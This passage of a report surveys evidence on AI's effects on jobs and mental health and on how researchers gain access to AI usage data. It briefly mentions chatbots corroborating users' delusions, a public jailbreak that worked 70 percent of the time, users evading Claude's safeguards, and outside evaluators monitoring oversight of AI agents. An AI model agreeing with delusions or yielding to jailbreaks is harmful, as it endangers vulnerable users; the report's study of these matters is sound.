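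Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists find no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the two most exposed groups would be about 5 percent of all workers, and an 11 percent fall among them would lower total employment by about half a percent. An effect of that size would be very hard to see in a national total, which helps explain why the Budget Lab at Yale, using the government's monthly household survey, finds little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

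### Is AI responsible for the gap?

The economists call their results descriptive and say they can't yet answer this question. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and for exposure to higher interest rates. It has also kept growing since interest rates peaked. The link with automation in the Claude logs is further circumstantial evidence that AI contributes to the gap.

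A fair amount of evidence points to causes other than AI. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, which suggests that part of it may come from a worse job market for graduates in general. Some of the gap also appeared before generative AI was widely used. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also cites a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs.

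The August revision also weakened one of the original results. With improved data, estimates that account for overall hiring at each firm still have the same direction but depend more on the choice of statistical model. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. ADP's clients aren't a random sample of employers, so I trust the direction of the result more than the 19 percent figure.

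*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives a similar estimate. It groups occupations by how much their exposure to AI has grown as the technology has improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations with the largest growth in exposure and rose by about 3 percent in the quarter with the smallest. The fall was about 15 percent among young workers without a bachelor's degree, which an oversupply of graduates can't easily explain.

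Payroll records also leave out freelancers, who may feel the effects first because clients can simply stop ordering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. But research on freelance work also found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

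### What Danish registers add

The payroll study compares occupations without knowing which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys to Denmark's national registers in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, so they could compare AI users with non-users. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accountants, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 completed each survey.

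Statistics Denmark selected the workers from its registers, so the researchers could match every answer to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The registers also help with non-response because they contain the age, pay and wealth of people who ignored the invitation, which researchers running an ordinary survey would have to guess.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed:

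estimated effect = change in users' earnings − change in non-users' earnings

If users already earned more before ChatGPT, the subtraction removes that difference. The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots daily. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

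Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the users who moved than for other employed workers, but too few moved to affect the average. About 8 percent of users whose employers did not promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the payroll study did, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for no more of it than workplaces that didn't. This is the best evidence so far against the simplest AI explanation, that employers are replacing junior workers with chatbots. If they were, the decline should be larger where employers promote chatbots.

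Comparing workplaces that encourage AI use with those that don't cannot rule out every kind of harm. If AI lowered the price of translation and every agency cut its hiring by 5 percent, whether or not it used AI, the estimated effect would be zero, because the comparison subtracts any change common to both groups. Many workers in both groups also use AI. About 41 percent had used chatbots at work even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged use but provided nothing else. If effects grow in proportion to use, that 35-point gap would capture only about a third of the effect of going from no users to all users.

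The Danish records also end in December 2024. AI agents have improved greatly since then, and the American gap grew by four points in the year to June 2026. The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots didn't change pay or hours much, but it doesn't measure how today's agents affect hiring.

### Why nobody ticked New York's box

Governments can also ask employers directly. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires many employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its WARN notice form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

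More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, according to the National Law Review. None of them said that automation had contributed. If their answers were accurate and the companies were typical, we could be 95 percent confident that automation contributed to fewer than about 2 percent of such filings.

Employers give a very different account in public. They cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Giella (2026) reports these figures in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, using a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

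Challenger counts jobs across the country and New York counts filings, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Employers have more reason to tell investors that AI allowed them to cut jobs, which may sound forward-looking, than to tick a box on a state form, which brings only unwelcome attention. Many managers may also not know how to answer, because a firm that loses customers, buys an AI system and reorganizes a department in the same year has several reasons for a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks the state needs to make clear what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

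New York's count of zero therefore provides very little evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Even if every employer filled in the form honestly, it would miss most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because that gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and companies don't have to file a notice when they stop recruiting trainees.

Other states are about to try something similar. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes a law signed in September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state must then publish quarterly totals. New York's legislature has gone further with a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for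 Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). These reports could cover hiring as well as layoffs, though employers would still be describing their own motives.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

For mental health, the largest figures come from a company. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of conversation:

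| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one category.

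These events are rare, so the classifier's errors can greatly distort the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rates in the announcement. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal planning were 0.05 percent, and the classifier found 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of other users. It would flag 0.15 percent of all users, and nearly three quarters of those flagged would be false alarms. If the classifier instead missed half the real cases and made no false alarms, the same 0.15 percent would mean a true share of 0.30 percent.

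In the announcement, clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether a user was really at risk. The agreement rate is therefore not evidence that clinicians checked these shares. Even for the task they did, the agreement is modest. If half the replies were desirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 71 to 77 percent is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

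OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer shares. It had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the old share, at least 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. That assumes new users resemble the old ones, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2 percent chatted for more than three hours at a stretch, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). These figures measure only time, and a teenager may disclose a crisis in a five-minute chat. Counting the warnings that OpenAI sends to parents wouldn't be a reliable substitute. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found those warnings had failed.

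### Why a share of users isn't a rate of harm

A suicide helpline has a very high share of suicidal callers, and nobody concludes that helplines cause suicide. ChatGPT could be making some of the people in OpenAI's 0.15 percent worse, helping others, and having no effect on the rest. The quantity that matters is a difference:

harm caused = rate among users − rate the same people would have had without AI

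OpenAI's logs contain information only about what happens when people use ChatGPT, not what would have happened without it. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion people with that risk, about 90,000 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some families would find distressing ChatGPT conversations on the person's phone, but those conversations alone couldn't show whether the chatbot had made a difference.

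Population surveys do not easily provide the missing baseline. Campbell et al. (2025) cite a national survey in which over 19 percent of US high-school students said they had considered attempting suicide in the previous 12 months. That is more than 100 times OpenAI's share, but the two figures are barely comparable. The survey asked American teenagers about thoughts over a year, while OpenAI looked for signs of planning or intent among users worldwide over a week. The difference in periods alone can have a large effect: OpenAI's weekly share of 0.15 percent would be the same over a year if the same people appeared in the count every week, but 7.8 percent if different people appeared each week.

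A fair comparison would need a probability sample that included people who don't use chatbots, with the same questions and period for everyone. It would also need to follow people over time, because those who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more. Even then, surveys and logs would measure different things, because some people tell a chatbot what they wouldn't tell an interviewer, and others do the reverse.

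### What a trial with 1,000 people could show

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined several kinds of evidence in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and conducted a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. They assigned trial participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

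Very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence, both in the trial and among ordinary users. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more also tended to be lonelier and socialize less. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would mostly hide how this group uses ChatGPT.

The trial can't show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of use, but participants largely decided how much to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Everyone also had access to ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it.

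A trial of this size is also too small to detect the most serious harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent, only one or two of 1,000 people would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups. They would also have to be ready to help anyone in danger, and that help would change the outcome. Trials are therefore more useful for studying common problems such as loneliness, and evidence on deaths will have to come mostly from records.

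### Death, hospital and poison-centre records

The fullest US source on suicide is the National Violent Death Reporting System. The CDC compiles it from death certificates, coroners' and medical examiners' reports, and police reports. A record can include written summaries of what the investigators found and, according to a presentation for the National Academies, about 600 variables.

These variables include the person's occupation but have no established field for conversations with a chatbot. Loneliness has no standard variable either, so researchers have looked for it in the written summaries, and they could do the same for AI use. USC CAIS's *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* describes a project that uses language models to look for new risk factors in more than 270,000 of these summaries.

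But a search of public records can find only what an investigator wrote down. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her family found her ChatGPT conversations five months after her death. A coroner who questioned all these people before then would have learned nothing about the chatbot.

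Data from these records are also published slowly. The CDC's first report to include all 50 states covers deaths in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (2026), published in March, used deaths from 2020 and 2021. At that pace, studies of people who died in 2025 would appear around 2030.

Hospitals record diagnoses in standard codes, which can show that a patient had a manic episode but not that a chatbot encouraged his delusions. Doctors' notes sometimes mention the chatbot. In one published case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several influences and not the main cause. They recommend that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use and how often. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)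 psychosis*, provisionally attribute such cases to a vulnerable user talking with a chatbot that agrees too readily. Case reports can show that something happens, but measuring how often would require studies of whole populations.

Poison centres report much faster, since US centres send data to a national system within minutes. They record the substance, how the person took it and whether it was deliberate, but not where the person got the idea. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and developed bromide poisoning and psychosis. A poison-centre database would record this as a bromide case. The doctors knew about ChatGPT only because the patient told them, and they never saw the conversation.

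### What lawsuits have brought to light

A lawsuit can reveal both a person's usage logs and the harm that person suffered. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

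Both figures may be correct, since each side chose what to count from the same conversations. The case suggests that OpenAI's records contained strong warning signs months before any death statistics would appear. But a flag doesn't mean that anybody read the messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing material.

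Lawsuits are a poor way to count harms because they over-represent people whose families could unlock a phone, find the chats and hire a lawyer. But they can force companies to produce evidence on a larger scale. In a copyright case in November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Several states have since subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such evidence often stays confidential, so a court may learn things that researchers still can't study.

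### Which harms would show up, and when

| Harm | What an AI company could detect | What outside records could detect | Delay in outside records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for young people | Which tasks users hand over, but not who wasn't hired | Falling employment by age and occupation | About six weeks for ADP; over a year for the latest Danish study |
| Layoffs due to AI | Almost nothing | Layoffs, with the employer's stated reason | None for WARN notices, which come before the layoff |
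| Suicide | Warning signs in chats, almost at once | Deaths, usually without any mention of AI | Years for detailed records; months for some lawsuits |
| Psychosis or mania | Possible symptoms in chats, almost at once | Diagnoses, with AI only in some doctors' notes | Months to years |
| Poisoning after bad advice | The advice, but not whether anyone followed it | The substance and the outcome | Minutes for poison centres |
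| Compulsive use and lost sleep | Long sessions and chats at 3 a.m. | Little, unless the person seeks treatment | Often never recorded |

The harms in the last row may affect the most people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbots. Most people with these problems will never appear in a coroner's file or a hospital database. OpenAI could find the users who chat every night until 3 a.m., but it would have to ask them whether the chatbot is keeping them awake or they started chatting because they couldn't sleep.

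## What happens when researchers depend on a company for access?

OpenAI could ask its late-night users why they are awake, but outside researchers can't reach those users unless OpenAI helps. Social media researchers have depended on companies in this way for years. Some received incomplete data, some lost access mid-project, and others could no longer afford access.

### What social media companies gave and took away

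Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and academics set up in 2018, gave researchers data on the links that people viewed and shared on Facebook. In September 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users, those who had not engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to identify their political leanings. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error.

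The Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto had found the problem by comparing the data with a report that Facebook published that August. The dataset alone gave little sign that anything was missing. Suppose politically engaged users and other users were equal in number, and 20 percent of the first group had shared a link to an unreliable site but only 10 percent of the second had. The true share would be 15 percent, but the dataset would give 20 percent because it left out the second group.

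New York University's Ad Observatory tried to avoid depending on Facebook for data. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the political advertisements they saw. In August 2021 Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts. Nicholas recounts that Facebook cited its terms of service and a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The volunteers had consented, the code was public, and outsiders had audited it for privacy and security. The FTC answered that its order didn't forbid the project and reprimanded Facebook for using it "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook also cited its terms of service, along with European privacy law, when it stopped a similar project on Instagram by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit.

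Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which public posts were spreading. Meta replaced it with the Content Library, which academics and non-profits have to apply to use. Scott (2025) reports in *The Case for Supporting Social Media Data Access* that experts want a widely accessible tool like CrowdTangle again, but that such projects would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

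Twitter, now X, announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data interface. *Wired* reported the next month that large-scale access would start at about $42,000 a month, so a two-year project would cost about $1 million. Nicholas recommends Twitter's former academic programme as a model for AI companies. It was a good service, but Twitter could end it at any time.

The companies had some good reasons for caution. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. The FTC later fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices. A company that shares data with researchers may therefore be blamed for how the researchers use it. Elon Musk, who owns X, said scammers and manipulators were abusing the free interface. Meta said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture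 of what people saw.

But privacy is a weak reason for restricting a tool that showed public posts, or an extension that copied advertisements shown to people who had agreed to it. *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* (Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker, 2026) argues that companies have abused privacy claims to avoid scrutiny, and that the threat of an expensive lawsuit can stop even legal research.

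### Meta's election studies

Meta gave outsiders a much larger role in its studies of the 2020 US election. Academics worked with Meta's staff on a series of experiments, and *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. Meta didn't pay the academics and couldn't suppress results just because it disliked them. But only Meta's staff could handle the raw data.

The project had appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe it from outside. He concluded in *Science* that the research was trustworthy but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", wasn't a model for future work. The academics could write what they wanted about the results, but they relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what was possible.

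In one experiment, researchers moved randomly chosen Facebook users from the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, to one that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the usual feed. In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the comparison in *Science*, writing that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that reduced misinformation, so the usual feed in the experiment was not the one people had in normal times.

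Suppose untrustworthy sources made up 4.5 percent of the chronological feed, 4 percent of the ranked feed in a normal month, and 3 percent of the ranked feed under the emergency settings. The experiment, which ran under the emergency settings, would find 50 percent more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed. In a normal month, the difference would be 12.5 percent. Random assignment still made the experiment a fair comparison of the two feeds Meta ran that autumn, but the experiment couldn't show how the ranked feed would have performed without the emergency changes.

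Similarly, if a company made its chatbot refuse more medical questions during an outside study of medical advice, the researchers would need to know when the change happened to interpret their results.

Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the academics in the Meta project, also co-wrote the six principles. One is that firms must not be able to block or vet findings. Lancieri and colleagues also want journals to make researchers publish the terms on which they received company data. They expect this to strengthen researchers' bargaining position, since companies would know the public could read their demands.

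### When the Federal Reserve lost its payroll data

A central bank can lose access too. The payroll company ADP had supplied the Federal Reserve with anonymized payroll data since at least 2018. *The American Prospect* reported in October 2025 that ADP had stopped after Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, referred to the data in a speech on August 28. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity influenced ADP's decision.

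The loss came at a bad time, because a government shutdown that began on October 1 delayed the official employment figures. ADP started publishing a weekly national estimate at the end of that month. This gave everyone a faster figure, but a published average is much less useful to economists than the records behind it, which they can break down to suit their questions.

ADP supplied its data to the Federal Reserve voluntarily, so the Fed had no guarantee of continued access, even though it had no commercial reason to embarrass ADP and its economists knew how to handle confidential data.

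### What Article 40 changes

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some companies to give researchers some access to their data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

Researchers can ask these companies directly for data that are already public, such as posts and the number of people who reacted to them. Non-profit groups as well as universities can do this if they meet conditions on independence and data security.

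To get data that aren't public, a researcher must be vetted. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. Her project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, or the company's efforts to reduce them.

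The national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base vets applications. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere can apply through their own country's regulator, which sends the Irish regulator an initial assessment. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether to make those changes. The detailed rules for this process took effect on October 29, 2025.

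Lancieri and colleagues point out that Article 40 applies only to the very largest platforms and only to systemic risks within the EU. A study of whether AI saves accountants in Ohio time wouldn't qualify. In the United States, senators reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act on January 7, 2026. The bill would have the National Science Foundation approve research projects and would let the FTC require companies to publish selected datasets.

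The Commission has used Article 40 against several companies. On October 24, 2025, Scott reports, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers easy enough access to public data. The companies can respond before the Commission decides. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases were about public posts, which are easier to share than private data. A right to public data is of little use for studying chatbots, because almost nothing that people type into them is public.

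How the law treats chatbots is less clear. Nicholas noted in 2024 that a chatbot with enough users might count as a very large search engine, but that its chats might be exempt as private conversations. OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT, and Article 40 didn't yet cover any stand-alone chatbot.

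Even if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, the designation might cover only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. Researchers could then request data on people looking for election news, but perhaps not on people who discussed suicide with it. Chatbots built into a social network that the Commission has already designated, such as Grok on X, are easier to bring under the law.

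### Anthropic opens its logs to three groups

No law required Anthropic to let outsiders study how people use Claude. In 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, which also ran the trial of AI-assisted programmers. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May.

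Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the arrangements in unusual detail. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for running the analyses. The conversations came only from individual plans. METR's sample was made up of Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It included sessions from before and after the release of a new model so that METR could compare use.

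The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, grouped the answers, and Anthropic's staff checked every group's description before passing on the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and submit a first draft.

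The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the research only for accuracy, users' privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. Anthropic asked the groups to correct descriptions of how Insights works. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

This nearly meets the standard that Lancieri and colleagues set. However, Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, which is a form of vetting even if Anthropic used it only for technical corrections. Anthropic also had the final say on which data to share. But researchers who use confidential US Census records accept checks too. Lancieri and colleagues explain that the Census Bureau reviews results to prevent disclosure, and that a project must have statistical merit and not threaten the Bureau's mission or reputation. The condition about mission and reputation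 is arguably broader than anything in Anthropic's list.

### Categories that nobody could check

The hardest problem in the pilot was that Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words a question, which a better contract wouldn't have changed. A poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

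Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's logs, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording was faulty.

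Anthropic's guidance to its partners shows how such errors arise. If Claude is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find something, even where it did nothing wrong. The system's instructions also slightly favour descriptions that make harm explicit, so a group of ordinary legal questions might be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore strongly advises against using these groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead, with an option such as "nothing notable".

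The warning matters for some of the pilot's own findings. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude judged both the user's mood and its own warmth from the same text, so a cheerful exchange might have led it to score both highly. The system's published accuracy tests don't address this problem because they covered conversation topics. Anthropic says nobody should cite the test results for judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

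The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. This is surprising because earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. The result may well be right, but the share depends heavily on which tasks Claude counted as consequential. An email asking a landlord to fix a tap affects another person, but most people wouldn't call it high-stakes.

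### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic altered or removed some groups because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It says it shared the vast majority of the results showing other kinds of misuse.

| Research group | Share of groups altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, not counting the question removed entirely | 3.33% | 3.85% |
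| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

If Stanford's percentage applies to its whole sample, it represents about 10,700 conversations. The effect of withholding 5 percent depends on the research question. It would make little difference to a study of how people write emails, but a study of how people defeat Claude's safeguards would lose nearly all of its material. Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had changed and why, so they can at least judge whether their conclusions are affected.

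Outsiders have studied this subject with other data. Nicholas describes how WildChat gave people free use of OpenAI's models, normally behind a paywall, in exchange for permission to collect their chats. WildChat found that one publicly available "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, worked 70 percent of the times people used it.

Anthropic also paid for a privacy check, giving specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. This will protect people better but hide more of the rare uses that researchers can't find anywhere else.

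### Do the embedded assessors see how people use AI?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety specialists work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

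The outside evaluators' published assignments don't include measuring how customers use AI. METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risks from the company's models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the company wants outside evaluators to monitor: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents on Anthropic's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", meaning use by OpenAI itself.

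METR therefore has much closer access to Anthropic's research than it had to people's use of Claude Code, for which it received only totals. Privacy is part of the reason, since customers haven't agreed to let METR read their chats. But a labour ministry won't learn from the assessors' reports how many people use AI at work, and the police won't learn how many use it for fraud.

These arrangements are still relevant to usage data because they show what companies restrict even when they promise deep access. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for how well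 the evidence supports the conclusions.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks, and that OpenAI must approve each staff member and any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people work for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

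Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make them more thorough.

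The disclosure terms in these agreements would be worth copying in studies of usage data. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI won't confirm something. If the researchers on Meta's election studies had published such a list, readers would have known more about the limits Meta set. The list wouldn't cover things the researchers didn't know to ask for, such as a temporary change to an algorithm.

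Another condition is delayed publication, which makes more sense for safety testing than for statistics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can stop criminals from exploiting a newly discovered flaw. It is harder to justify for a finding that many teenagers use a chatbot at 3 a.m., because it would mainly give the company time to prepare its response.

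### Three routes, and what a company can block

Nicholas compares three ways for researchers to learn how people use AI. Users can donate their own records, and companies can publish transparency reports or give researchers direct access to their data. He favors encouraging all three. They differ greatly in how much control the company keeps.

In data donation, users can send their chats to researchers through an interface the company builds, or download the chats and share them. The company decides what the interface shares. Nicholas gives the example of one that shares a user's prompts without the chatbot's replies, or only the last five conversations. Downloads are harder to restrict because privacy laws in the EU and California give people a right to a copy of their data. But when Nicholas wrote in August 2024, ChatGPT was the only one of five major chatbots that let users download their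 chats.

Researchers can also write a browser extension that copies what users see, as researchers at New York University did. The company can still redesign its pages, block automated copying, or threaten to sue. Extensions don't work in phone apps, so researchers may need to record the screen instead. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data this way with users' consent, and to make clear that companies won't be punished for allowing it.

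Transparency reports give the company the most control, because it chooses the topics, the definitions and the timing. OpenAI Signals is one such report, though its detailed documentation makes it much better than most. Nicholas suggests that outside experts should choose some of the questions. For example, if someone fell ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials could ask how many people used it to diagnose that illness. Even an honest company might struggle to answer, because some of them would be testing the chatbot after reading about the case.

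| Route | What researchers get | What the company can block |
|---|---|---|
| Donation through a company's interface | The chats of people who volunteer | Any part of the chats, or the whole interface |
| Donation by download | A volunteer's chat history | Little where the law gives a right to it, though the option may be hard to find |
| Donation through a browser extension | What a volunteer sees on screen | Automated copying, and researchers' accounts |
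| Transparency report | Totals that the company has calculated | Any topic, breakdown or edition |
| Voluntary direct access | Answers about a sample of all users | The researchers, their questions, some results, and any later study |
| Access under Article 40 | Data needed to study systemic risks | Nothing by itself, though it can ask the regulator to change a request |

The data sources that a company can least easily block also tend to have the worst samples. People who download their chats and send them to a university are unusual, and recruiting more of them wouldn't make the sample representative. Direct access can avoid this selection bias because a company can sample from all its users. A researcher who wants a representative sample of Claude's users therefore has to ask Anthropic, although the users themselves are probably a more reliable source of data from one year to the next.

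AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer forms of access that don't release full conversations. Nicholas describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, grade the answers, and estimated that their model reached about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Training it cost about $300. A competitor could do the same with a large set of leaked or donated chats. This is a reasonable argument against publishing millions of raw conversations, but a much weaker one against publishing totals.

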